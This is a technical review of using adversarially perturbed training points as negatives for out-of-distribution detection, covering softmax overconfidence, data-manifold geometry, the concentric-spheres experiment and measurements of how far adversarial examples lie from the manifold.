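# Adversarially perturbed training points as negatives for out-of-distribution detection

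## Background: overconfidence, adversarial perturbations and the data manifold

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution behind a classifier's training data. A classifier of handwritten digits can only answer with a digit, whether the image shows a seven, a letter or a horse. A detector flags the letter and the horse so that a person or another system can handle them. One way to build a detector is to train the classifier on negatives, which are inputs that belong to no class, and penalise confident answers on them. Negatives are hard to collect because almost anything may turn up in use, so some methods make them from the training data. These methods move each training point a long way in an adversarial direction, one that raises the classifier's loss, on the assumption that the point is then outside the region where real data lie.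 This approach connects OOD detection with research on adversarial robustness. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues note in *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) that the two fields have mostly developed separately.

### The detection task and its measures

A detector is a function g(x) that equals 1 when x comes from the training distribution (in-distribution, or ID) and 0 when it does not (OOD). Karunanayake and colleagues also distinguish near OOD inputs, whose unseen class resembles a known one, from far OOD inputs, whose class does not. For a digit classifier, letters are near OOD and horses are far OOD. In practice, the detector computes an uncertainty score for each input and flags the input as OOD if the score reaches a threshold.

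The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random ID input, so a perfect detector reaches 100% and guessing gives 50%. FPR90 is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags at the single threshold where it catches 90% of OOD inputs, so lower is better.

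Suppose ten OOD inputs score 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.20, and five ID inputs score 0.55, 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The OOD input has the higher score in 46 of the 50 OOD-ID pairs, so the AUROC is 92%. Catching nine of the ten OOD inputs requires lowering the threshold to 0.50. One of the five ID inputs scores above that, so FPR90 is 20%.

These definitions follow *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018). *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reverses the roles of ID and OOD images, using "false positive rate" for the share of OOD images accepted as ID when 95% of ID images are accepted.

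### Why softmax confidence fails

The last layer of a classifier produces a score f_k(x) for each class k. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and the largest probability usually serves as the classifier's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed flagging inputs with low confidence. Their classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, gave random Gaussian noise an average confidence of 91%, more than the 86% it gave to the digits it misclassified. Yet the AUROC between digits and noise was 90%, because most digits scored higher still. Softmax confidence therefore ranked inputs fairly well even though it was badly wrong as a probability. The ranking weakens as out-of-distribution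 inputs come closer to the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on *Wall Street Journal* text, the AUROC was 80% on tweets but only 61% on weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire.

For a large class of networks the fault is structural. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks with the ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. They proved that for almost any input x, multiplied by an ever larger factor α, the confidence tends to certainty:

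max over k of p_k(αx) → 1 as α → ∞

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and computes a linear function plus a constant on each. A ray from the origin crosses finitely many of these regions and then stays in one that extends to infinity. There the gap between the leading class's score and every other score eventually grows in proportion to α, and the softmax exponentiates the gap. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical linear parts on a region, which Hein and colleagues call a very weak condition. The argument does not depend on how the network got its weights, so training alone is unlikely to prevent the overconfidence. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, does not prevent it either.

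The theorem does not apply directly to images, because it concerns inputs that grow without bound and pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until their classifiers reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. After they projected the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, the classifiers still assigned more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images on each of four datasets. So overconfidence also occurs well within the space of possible images. The theorem describes only the limit at infinity and does not show how close to real data the overconfidence begins.

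### The data manifold

To say how far an input is from the data, we need some description of where the data lie. A 28 by 28 pixel image of a digit is a point in a 784-dimensional space. Almost every point in that space looks like static, and real digits vary in far fewer than 784 ways, such as in slant and stroke width. The manifold hypothesis is the idea that real data lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, called the data manifold.

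*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) defines the codimension of a manifold as d − k, where d is the dimension of the surrounding space and k is the dimension of the manifold. At each point, k independent tangent directions run along the manifold, and the remaining d − k normal directions are at right angles to it. A circle on a sheet of paper has dimension 1 and codimension 1. Its tangent follows the curve, and its normal points towards or away from the centre. If 784-pixel digit images formed a manifold of dimension 15, the codimension would be 769, and a step in a random direction would have on average only 15/784, or about 2%, of its squared length along the manifold. Random steps therefore almost always leave a manifold of high codimension, but this reasoning does not cover adversarial steps, because they are not random.

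Distance also depends on the norm. The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The two can differ widely in high dimensions. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.3 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.3 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4.

A ball of radius r around a training point x contains every point within r of x, while a sphere contains only the points at distance exactly r. In the ℓ∞ norm, the ball is a cube and the sphere is its surface. A search for negatives over the whole ball may return a point that has hardly moved from x and still belongs to its class. Searching only the sphere guarantees a point at distance r from x, but that point may still lie on or near the data manifold, which may curve or run straight through the sphere.

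The points within ε of the manifold form a tube with the full dimension d. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that, for small enough ε, balls of radius ε around any fixed number of training points fill a share of this tube that tends to zero as the codimension grows. When the codimension is high, negatives near the training points therefore sample a minute part of the space off the manifold, and any effect they have beyond that part comes from the network's generalisation.

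### Making an adversarial perturbation

An adversarial example, in the usual sense, is an input with a barely noticeable change that alters the classifier's answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a recipe with a single step. Compute the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input, keep only the sign of each coordinate, and move every coordinate by ε in that direction:

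x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

If the loss were linear, no other step with an ℓ∞ norm of at most ε would raise it more. The same is true of the actual loss in logistic regression, a simple two-class model.

For example, such a model with the score z = 2x₁ − x₂ gives class A the probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A point of class A at (1, 0.5) has a score of 1.5 and a probability of 82%. The loss rises as z falls, so the gradient points along (−2, 1) and has the signs (−1, +1). A step with ε = 0.6 leads to (0.4, 1.1), where the score is −0.3 and the probability of class A is 43%, so the model now predicts class B. A step with ε = 3 leads to (−2, 3.5), where the score is −7.5 and the probability of class B is more than 99.9%. The model becomes more certain as the point moves further past the boundary, in line with the theorem on ReLU networks.

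Suppose that all real data of class A have x₂ = 0.5, so their manifold is a horizontal line. The step with ε = 0.6 has a Euclidean length of 0.85, but the new point is only 0.6 away from the line because part of the step was along it. If the score were z = 2x₁, the whole step would be along the line and would end at another possible data point. The gradient comes from the classifier and need not point off the manifold. Researchers disagree about what happens in practice. Hein and colleagues, citing Stutz, Hein and Schiele, treat adversarial examples as typically off the manifold, while Gilmer and colleagues found them on the manifold in an experiment with concentric spheres.

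Neural networks are not linear over long distances, so Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, take many small steps of size η:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + η · sign(∇ₓ L(x(t), y)) ]

The projection Π maps any point outside the permitted ball to the nearest point inside it. The procedure is known as projected gradient descent (PGD), although here it maximizes the loss. For an ℓ2 perturbation, the gradient divided by its length replaces the gradient's sign. Mądry and colleagues observed that larger perturbations correlate less with the gradient at the starting point. At the large radii needed for negatives, one long step and forty short ones may well end at different points.

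### Replacing the label

Adversarial training, the standard defence against such attacks, finds the perturbation within the ball that raises the loss most and trains the network to still give the original label y. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to requesting labels for new points from a rule that "copies labels from nearby points". The rule is sound for small radii because an image of a seven still shows a seven after faint noise is added.

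Training for OOD detection perturbs points as adversarial training does, but it teaches the network to be uncertain at the perturbed point instead of predicting the original label. These targets contradict each other at any given point, so the right one depends on the radius at which, for example, a perturbed image of a seven stops being a seven. Grosse and colleagues used an early related method to detect attacks, assigning adversarial examples to an extra "dustbin" class, as Abbasi and Gagné recount in *Out-distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

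The training loss has two terms whatever the source of the negatives. In the form that Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, use, it is

mean over ID pairs (x, y) of [ −log p(y | x) ] + λ · mean over negatives x̃ of [ KL(U ‖ p(· | x̃)) ]

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the predicted probability of the correct class rises. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prediction to the uniform distribution U, which gives each of K classes the probability 1/K. It is zero when the prediction is uniform and grows as the prediction becomes more confident. The weight λ balances the two terms. Other versions differ only in how they define an uncertain prediction. In *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018), the network outputs a Dirichlet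 distribution, which is a distribution over possible class probabilities, and is trained to make it flat on OOD inputs.

### Other sources of negatives

Using real data from another source as negatives is the strongest alternative to using perturbed training points. Hendrycks and colleagues named this practice outlier exposure. The auxiliary outliers come from a large, varied dataset that does not overlap with the OOD test inputs. Using Wikipedia sentences as outliers reduced a newsgroup-post classifier's FPR90 from 42.4% to 4.9%. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that the method does not solve cases with very diverse normal data or very subtle anomalies.

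Random noise is easy to produce, but training on it helps mainly with far OOD inputs. When Hein and colleagues used smoothed noise as negatives for CIFAR-10, the AUROC against photographs of house numbers rose from 85.0% to 97.8%, but against CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar photographs, it fell from 85.6% to 85.0%. They then perturbed the noise adversarially towards high confidence before training on it. The factor by which noise had to be scaled up to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3, so the overconfident region moved farther out but did not disappear.

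Generated samples are meant to lie closer to the data. Lee and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator competes with a discriminator, to produce points on the low-density edge of the training distribution. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) repeated the approach on a toy problem and found that the samples didn't cover parts of the edge. On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues measured an AUROC of 88.1% without negatives, 89.6% with GAN samples and 97.2% after further training on real outliers.

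A two-dimensional demonstration by Lee and colleagues motivates using negatives close to the data. With 100 negatives scattered over a square of side 100, their classifier remained overconfident around the two classes. With 100 negatives from a square of side 40, nearer the data, it was confident only on the classes and uncertain across the rest of the larger square. Perturbed training points are close to the data by construction, and making them requires neither training a generator nor finding a second dataset. But closeness alone is not sufficient. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the hardest outliers, detection improved on the hardest anomalies but became slightly worse on plain noise.

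## The concentric spheres experiment: errors on the manifold itself

Perturbed training points are useful as negatives only if the perturbation takes them off the data manifold. This is hard to check with photographs or text, because nobody can write down the manifold. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested an earlier proposal that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, using an artificial dataset whose manifold has a simple formula. They found adversarial examples on the manifold, yet later papers on OOD detection cite the experiment as evidence that adversarial directions lead off it.

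### A classifier with no errors in 20 million samples

The data lie on two concentric spheres in a 500-dimensional space, with one class at norm 1 and the other at norm 1.3. To generate a point, Gilmer and colleagues drew 500 independent normal random numbers as coordinates and rescaled the vector to one of the two norms, which makes all points on a sphere equally likely. A sphere of radius 1.15 separates the classes perfectly. The distance from any point to the manifold is the difference between its norm and 1 or 1.3, whichever is nearer.

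Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, drawing new ones at every step. They then tested it on another 10 million points from each sphere and found no errors.

Next they searched for errors with what they call a manifold attack. An ordinary attack may move a point anywhere within a ball, but this one must keep the point's norm constant. It repeatedly takes a gradient step that raises the probability of the wrong class, then rescales the point to its original norm. The resulting point lies on the same sphere as the starting point, so it belongs to the same class and is equally likely under the data distribution. If the network misclassifies it, the error is on the manifold.

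The attack found such errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from the starting points, while two random points on the inner sphere are typically √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. A typical data point is therefore much closer to an error than to other sampled points, even though none of 20 million random samples was an error.

Errors on the spheres themselves occur only in high dimensions. A network trained on 100 points from two circles in the plane made no errors on either circle. The highest dimension at which the attack found no errors was about 60.

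### How errors can be both rare and close

A simpler network makes the mechanism visible. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. After a rotation of the coordinates, it computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and assigns the point to the outer sphere if the sum exceeds 1. The network is perfect only if every weight αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² = 0.59 and 1. But a random point spreads its squared length almost evenly over the 500 coordinates, so the sum depends mainly on the average weight, and weights that are too high offset weights that are too low.

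Suppose half of the weights are 1.2 and half are 0.4, all of them wrong. The average is 0.8, so a random point on the inner sphere gives a sum near 0.8 and one on the outer sphere gives a sum near 1.35. Both points are classified correctly. A point on the inner sphere is misclassified only if more than 75% of its squared length is in the coordinates with weight 1.2. A random point has about 50% there, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so random sampling will practically never produce an error. Yet a typical point can reach 75% by moving only 0.26 along the sphere.

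When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a fixed set of a million points, 394 of its 500 weights fell outside the correct range, and they estimated its error rate at about 10⁻¹¹. With a continuous supply of new points, all 500 weights were correct and no adversarial examples existed. In a further run that started from correct weights, adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 training steps while the average test loss continued to fall.

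For any classifier that does make errors, Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit on how far away the errors can be. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, then the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The bound comes from the case in which the errors form a spherical cap, meaning all points whose first coordinate exceeds some height h. On a sphere of radius 1, each coordinate of a random point is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance 1/n. A cap that covers a share μ of the sphere therefore starts at h = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. A typical point has a first coordinate close to 0 and has to move about h to enter the cap.

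For μ = 0.01 and n = 500, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and √500 is 22.4, so the distance is 0.104. A cap with 1% of the surface sounds like a small region around a pole, but in 500 dimensions its edge comes close to the equator, where nearly all of the surface is. (The proof sketch in the paper contains an additional factor of √2. The curve that Gilmer and colleagues plot omits it and closely matches the distances they measured on simulated caps.)

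For a given amount of error, a cap gives the largest average distance to the nearest error because it is the most compact arrangement. Any other arrangement has more of the sphere close to it. If the same 1% of errors formed two caps at opposite poles, the average distance would fall from 0.104 to about 0.080, because each point's distance would be measured to the nearer cap. The general result is an isoperimetric inequality, related to the theorem that a sphere has the least surface area for its volume.

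Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, give a version for sets that cover at least half of a sphere. The share of the sphere within a distance ε of such a set, measured along the surface, is at least

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

For n = 500 this is about 95% at ε = 0.1 and 99.98% at ε = 0.18.

Reducing the error rate increases the distance to the errors only slowly. At μ = 10⁻⁷, a rate 100,000 times lower than in the example above, the limit rises from 0.104 to 0.23. The ReLU network's 0.18 is within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues also compared three architectures, with training sets ranging from 1,000 points to unlimited data, and found average distances close to the limit in every case. Their search does not always find the nearest error, so the true distances may be somewhat smaller.

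The limit does not apply when μ is zero, and errors on this dataset are avoidable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that should classify the two spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, from a modest amount of data.

### Where a longer step ends

Methods that create negatives take a longer step than an attacker needs, on the assumption that a longer step ends farther from the manifold. In the spheres experiment, a tangential step of length ε from the inner sphere, which has radius 1, ends at a point with norm √(1 + ε²), by Pythagoras' theorem. For ε = 0.18 the norm is 1.016, so the point is only 0.016 from the inner sphere. For ε = 0.83 the norm is 1.3, and the point is on the sphere of the other class.

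| Step length from the inner sphere | Norm after a tangential step | Distance to the nearer sphere | Norm after a step straight outwards | Distance to the nearer sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 1.016 | 0.016 | 1.18 | 0.12 |
| 0.30 | 1.044 | 0.044 | 1.30 | 0 |
| 0.57 | 1.151 | 0.149 | 1.57 | 0.27 |
| 0.83 | 1.300 | 0 | 1.83 | 0.53 |
| 1.20 | 1.562 | 0.262 | 2.20 | 0.90 |

The distance from the manifold therefore rises, falls back to zero and rises again. Between the spheres it never exceeds 0.15. Only a step longer than 2.3 is certain to end outside both spheres, whatever its direction.

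A random direction in 500 dimensions is nearly tangent to the sphere. Its component along the radius has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or 0.045, so 95% of random directions are within about 5 degrees of the tangent plane. A random step of length 0.83 from the inner sphere usually ends with a norm between 1.24 and 1.36, on or near the outer sphere.

Adversarial directions are not random, and another measurement by Gilmer and colleagues suggests where they lead. They searched the gap between the spheres for the nearest point that the network assigned to the outer sphere. On average, this point was 0.08 from the starting point and had a norm of 1.07. These averages imply that about three quarters of the squared length of the step was along the radius, compared with 0.2% for a random direction. The shortest route to an error in this experiment therefore led mostly off the manifold, but it also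 led towards the other class. A point that continued in the same direction would reach the outer sphere after a total distance of about 0.33.

A negative that lands on the other sphere is a valid data point with the wrong target, so the two terms of the training loss conflict there. Two studies of the same kind of data illustrate that the network's output does not reveal this problem.

Nagarajan and Kolter had found that a trained network misclassifies every training point when it is moved along its radius to the other sphere. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann, 2021) traces these errors to the network relying on a point's direction rather than its length, and finds that a larger bias term in the output layer corrects them.

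In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) used spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions and a classifier that computes the norm but ignores 10 of the coordinates. Its accuracy on random points is nearly 100%. Yet changing only the ignored coordinates can move any point on the inner sphere to the outer sphere, a distance of about 0.70 for a typical point, and the classifier still assigns it to the inner sphere.

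### What later papers cite the experiment for

*Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) trains text classifiers to be uncertain at the end of a large adversarial step. To justify the direction of this step, it cites two papers, one by Gilmer and colleagues and one by Stutz, Hein and Schiele, as having shown that the direction "points outward the data manifold". *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (Hu and Khan, 2021) cites the same two papers for the claim that a sphere around a training point lies outside the manifold if its radius is large enough.

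*Adversarial Spheres* does not show either of these things. In its central experiment, Gilmer and colleagues found adversarial examples on the manifold, and they concluded that their results "challenge whether or not this assumption holds in general". They did not study how the size of a step affects its distance from the manifold, and on their own dataset a step with a large radius can land back on the data. The citation of Stutz, Hein and Schiele has to be judged separately.

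The experiment does support the weaker claim that adversarial search can find points off the manifold where a network is wrong. Errors in the gap between the spheres were about half as far from the data as errors on the manifold. Gilmer and colleagues also found errors far outside the gap, at norms as low as 0.6 and as high as 2.4, and the network confidently assigned some points with a norm above 2 to the inner sphere. Points like these would make good negatives, because they are far from all real data and the network is confident about them. But a method would have to check that its points are of this kind, and with real data there is no formula for the manifold to check them against.

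It is uncertain how far the warning applies to real data, because each sphere is a 499-dimensional surface in a 500-dimensional space. Its codimension is therefore one, and only one line is perpendicular to it at any point. Images and text embeddings probably have a much higher codimension, so a long step is much less likely to return to the manifold by accident. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell raise a second difference, describing the spheres as under-sampled. They also argue that adversarial examples exist even around manifolds that a network classifies perfectly. *Distance Learner* (2022) reports a related experiment with concentric spheres of lower dimension inside a larger space, where a standard classifier again made no test errors but still had adversarial examples.

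The distance bound does not carry over to images unchanged. A sphere varies equally in all directions, whereas most of the variation among MNIST digits is in about 100 of 784 directions. Gilmer and colleagues used this to construct a region that contains 1% of the digits but lies at an average Euclidean distance of 6.59 from a digit. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3. On the spheres, the errors of trained networks were about as far away as the geometry allows, but on MNIST they could in principle be much farther away at the same error rate.

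## Measuring how far adversarial examples lie from the manifold

The other paper that Kong et al. and Hu and Khan cite is *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018), which measures how far adversarial examples lie from the manifold for images of letters and digits. It is much better evidence than *Adversarial Spheres* that adversarial steps leave the manifold, but it covers only short steps, and random steps would probably have given nearly the same distances.

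### Letters with a known manifold

Stutz and colleagues created a dataset called FONTS from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program randomly shifts, shears, scales and rotates a letter to produce an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Shift and shear take two numbers each, and scale and rotation take one each, so all images of one letter in one typeface form a six-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional pixel space.

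They trained convolutional networks on these images and attacked them with PGD, allowing each pixel to change by up to ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each attack started from a random point within this limit and stopped as soon as the network's prediction changed.

To find the distance of an adversarial image x̃ from the manifold, they looked for the six numbers z whose image was closest to it:

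distance = min over z of ‖x̃ − dec(z)‖₂

Here dec(z) is the image that the program draws for z, with the same letter and typeface as the original test image x. The program is differentiable, so gradient-based optimisation could find the minimum in 100 steps. The closest image was almost always x itself. The distance to the manifold was therefore nearly equal to the length of the perturbation, ‖x̃ − x‖₂, so the perturbation was almost perpendicular to the manifold.

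Because the letter and typeface are fixed, this measurement can overestimate the distance to the whole manifold but not underestimate it. An image that had turned into a different letter would still count as far away. Comparing the distance with the perturbation's length is also a lenient test of the perturbation's direction. If a perturbation starts on a flat surface and its component along the surface is a quarter of its length, it still ends at 97% of its length from the surface, because √(1 − 0.25²) = 0.97. At 45 degrees to the surface, it ends at 71%.

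### Handwritten digits with an approximated manifold

Nobody has a formula for the manifold of EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST. Stutz and colleagues therefore approximated it around each test image x with a flat subspace. They took 50 nearest neighbours x₁, …, x₅₀ from the data and used the differences xᵢ − x as directions along the manifold. For a perturbation δ, the distance is the part that no combination of these directions can reproduce:

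distance = min over β of ‖δ − Σ βᵢ(xᵢ − x)‖₂

This is an ordinary least-squares problem. The distance again nearly equalled the length of the perturbation. *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, by Stutz, Hein and Schiele, also reports clear distances from the manifold on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and with a different attack that limits the perturbation's Euclidean length.

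The perturbations were small. For the main attack, the histograms in the supplement cover Euclidean distances up to about 1.2, while changing every pixel by the permitted 0.3 would give a distance of 8.4. Stopping at the first wrong answer keeps the perturbations small, whereas a method designed to make negatives moves points further. Neither experiment varied the perturbation radius to test whether distance from the manifold keeps growing with it.

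In theory, the loss gradient at x should be perpendicular to the manifold if the network classifies all real images near x equally well. The loss is then constant on the manifold around x, so the gradient has no tangential component. This argument holds only in the immediate neighbourhood of x. It also applies only to the gradient itself, whereas an ℓ∞ attack uses the gradient's sign, which can have a tangential component. For example, if the gradient is (3, 1) and the manifold runs along (1, −3), the gradient is exactly normal to the manifold, but the sign step goes along (1, 1) and has 20% of its squared length along the manifold.

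### Adversarial examples made in latent space

Stutz and colleagues also searched for adversarial examples on the manifold. For each class of digits they trained a generative model with an encoder, which compresses an image to a latent code of ten numbers, and a decoder, which turns such a code back into an image. Their attack perturbs the code instead of the pixels:

maximise L(f(dec(enc(x) + ζ)), y) over ζ, with ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η = 0.3

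Here f is the classifier. The decoder draws only one class, so the true label should stay the same. On FONTS, the attack could use the drawing program itself as the decoder.

The resulting changes were meaningful, such as a bolder stroke or an 8 without its tail, and were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial perturbations, which looked like noise. On EMNIST, the images made this way were closer to the approximated manifold than ordinary adversarial examples, although the decoder sometimes produced shapes that no longer looked like real characters.

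With more training data, the test error fell and the latent attack succeeded less often, but the ordinary attack's success rate barely changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that errors on the manifold, like those on the spheres, are failures to generalise. Training on the latent attack's images with their original labels also lowered the test error, especially when training images were scarce.

### A random step leaves almost as directly

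The distances on FONTS and EMNIST are less surprising once we compare them with those of random steps. A random direction in D dimensions has on average k/D of its squared length along a flat manifold of dimension k, because each coordinate has on average 1/D and we can rotate the coordinates so that the first k run along the manifold. The remaining distance from the manifold is about

√(1 − k/D) × step length

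For k = 50 and D = 784, which match the EMNIST approximation, the tangential share is 6.4% and the distance is 0.97 of the step length. Nearly all individual directions give between 0.95 and 0.98. For the six-dimensional surfaces of FONTS, the distance is 0.996 of the step length. An exactly perpendicular step would therefore end about 3% farther from the manifold than a random one on EMNIST, and less than 1% farther on FONTS.

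Real image manifolds may have fewer than 50 dimensions. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, give estimates between 13 and 38 for MNIST and between 9 and 32 for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 coordinates. Even with the highest estimates, a random step ends 0.975 times its length away from the manifold on MNIST and 0.995 times its length away on CIFAR-10.

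Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, made the comparison directly. They approximated the manifold around each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and measured how much of each adversarial perturbation lay along it. ImageNet, the third dataset, consists of larger photographs. Squaring the average ratios that they report gives these approximate figures:

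| Dataset | Tangential share, adversarial | Tangential share, random | Distance per unit of step, adversarial | Distance per unit of step, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.4% | 2.0% | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet | 3.3% | 2.4% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

On MNIST and ImageNet, adversarial perturbations were slightly less perpendicular to the manifold than random ones would be. However, the autoencoders approximate the manifold only roughly. Their reconstructions differed from the originals by an average of 2.1 on MNIST and 7.9 on CIFAR-10, more than the attack's maximum perturbation lengths of 2 and 0.5. The measurements of direction therefore depend on the approximate surface having the right orientation even where its position is wrong.

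The circles of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell avoid this problem because their manifold is known exactly. The two classes are circles of radius 1 and 3 in the same plane, inside a higher-dimensional space. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell took single adversarial steps of length 1 and measured the angle between each step and the normal directions. The last column below gives the probability for a random direction, which follows from the geometry.

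| Codimension | Adversarial steps within 10° of normal | Random steps within 10° of normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At low codimension, an adversarial step points off the manifold much more reliably than a random step. This advantage has nearly gone at a codimension of 100, and at 500 the random step is more reliable.

Choosing the perturbation adversarially increases the network's loss. In experiments by Shamir and colleagues, the part of a perturbation along the manifold accounted for only 8% of the change in the network's scores on MNIST, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. An attack restricted to directions along the manifold needed a perturbation 3.6 to 6.2 times as long as an unrestricted one, while an attack restricted to directions off the manifold needed one only 1% to 3% longer.

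Haldar and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to the part of each first-layer neuron's weights that is perpendicular to the data. On real data this part contributes almost a constant, so training does little to shrink it, but an off-manifold perturbation can change the neuron's output through it. For a class of two-layer ReLU networks, they proved that the perturbation needed to cause an error shrinks as the codimension grows.

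Loss on the original label may not be the right quantity to maximise for OOD detection. A detector fails when the network is confident about an input outside the data distribution, whichever class it predicts. A random step may end at a point that the network still confidently assigns to the original class, and that point would be a useful negative even though its loss is low. An adversarial search that stops just past the decision boundary may end where the network is already uncertain, so training on that point would have little effect.

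Some models are uncertain off the manifold even without training on negatives. In *Success of Uncertainty-Aware Deep Models Depends on Data Manifold Geometry*, Penrod, Termotto and colleagues (2022) compared six methods of estimating uncertainty. On a two-dimensional dataset that fills its space, only the two methods that measure distance from the data handled OOD points well. When the models were trained on MNIST and tested on pictures of clothing, all six methods gave high uncertainty. In a toy example with data along a line in a plane, the networks in an ensemble learned different decision boundaries away from the line, so they disagreed there. Clothing is an easy OOD test for a digit classifier, so the MNIST result may not extend to near-OOD inputs.

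Several methods for text perturb embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a network, so pixel measurements apply to them only by analogy. *GeoDetect* (2026) reports that in CLIP, a model that relates images to text, adversarial images produced embeddings with more of their energy in directions that clean embeddings rarely use. This fits the claim that adversarial examples leave the manifold, but a comparison with clean embeddings cannot show whether the effect comes from choosing the perturbation adversarially or would follow from any large perturbation.

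### Covering the neighbourhood of a manifold

High codimension makes it easy to leave the manifold, and it also makes the space around the manifold hard to cover. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with two parallel squares of side 20, one per class, a distance of 2 apart. With a grid of 450 training points, balls of radius 1 around the points cover both squares completely but miss most of the space within distance 1 of the squares. In d-dimensional space, the balls fill at most about π/d of that region, which is 26% at a codimension of 10, 3% at 100 and 0.6% at 500.

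The reason is that the ball around each training point gets narrower with height above the square. A point at height 0.9 is inside a ball of radius 1 only if its sideways distance from the training point is at most √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44. In high dimensions, almost all of the tube's volume is near its outer surface, where the balls are narrowest.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, avoids this problem. At height 0.9, the other square is 1.1 away, so the classifier needs only a training point on the nearer square that is less than 1.1 away, which allows a sideways distance of up to 0.63. The difference multiplies with each dimension of the manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that, for flat manifolds of this kind, a learner that is correct only inside the balls needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points as the nearest-neighbour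 classifier, or about 34 million times as many for k = 50.

A neural network also generalises beyond the balls, so the theorem describes a worst case. In their experiment, however, this generalisation was incomplete. After adversarial training with perturbations of length 1 on the 450 points, they could still find adversarial examples at shorter distances, and finding them became easier as the codimension rose. Training sets of 1,682 and 6,498 points helped, but the networks remained less robust than the nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points. The same difficulty applies to negatives placed around each training point.

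### Curvature and other classes at larger radii

The formula √(1 − k/D) treats the manifold as flat, which is reasonable only for steps that are short compared with its radius of curvature. For example, a step from a point on a circle of radius 1 towards the centre is normal to the circle. The distance from the circle grows to 1 at the centre and then shrinks, so a step of length 2 ends back on the circle. The flat approximation would give a distance of 2 for that step, because it measures from the tangent line at the starting point.

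A manifold's medial axis is the set of points that have more than one closest point on the manifold. For a circle, this is the centre. The manifold's reach is the smallest distance between it and its medial axis. A step perpendicular to the manifold and shorter than the reach always ends at a distance from the manifold equal to the step's length, but a longer step may end closer than that. To choose a radius on geometric grounds, we would need to know the reach, which nobody has measured for the datasets in these experiments.

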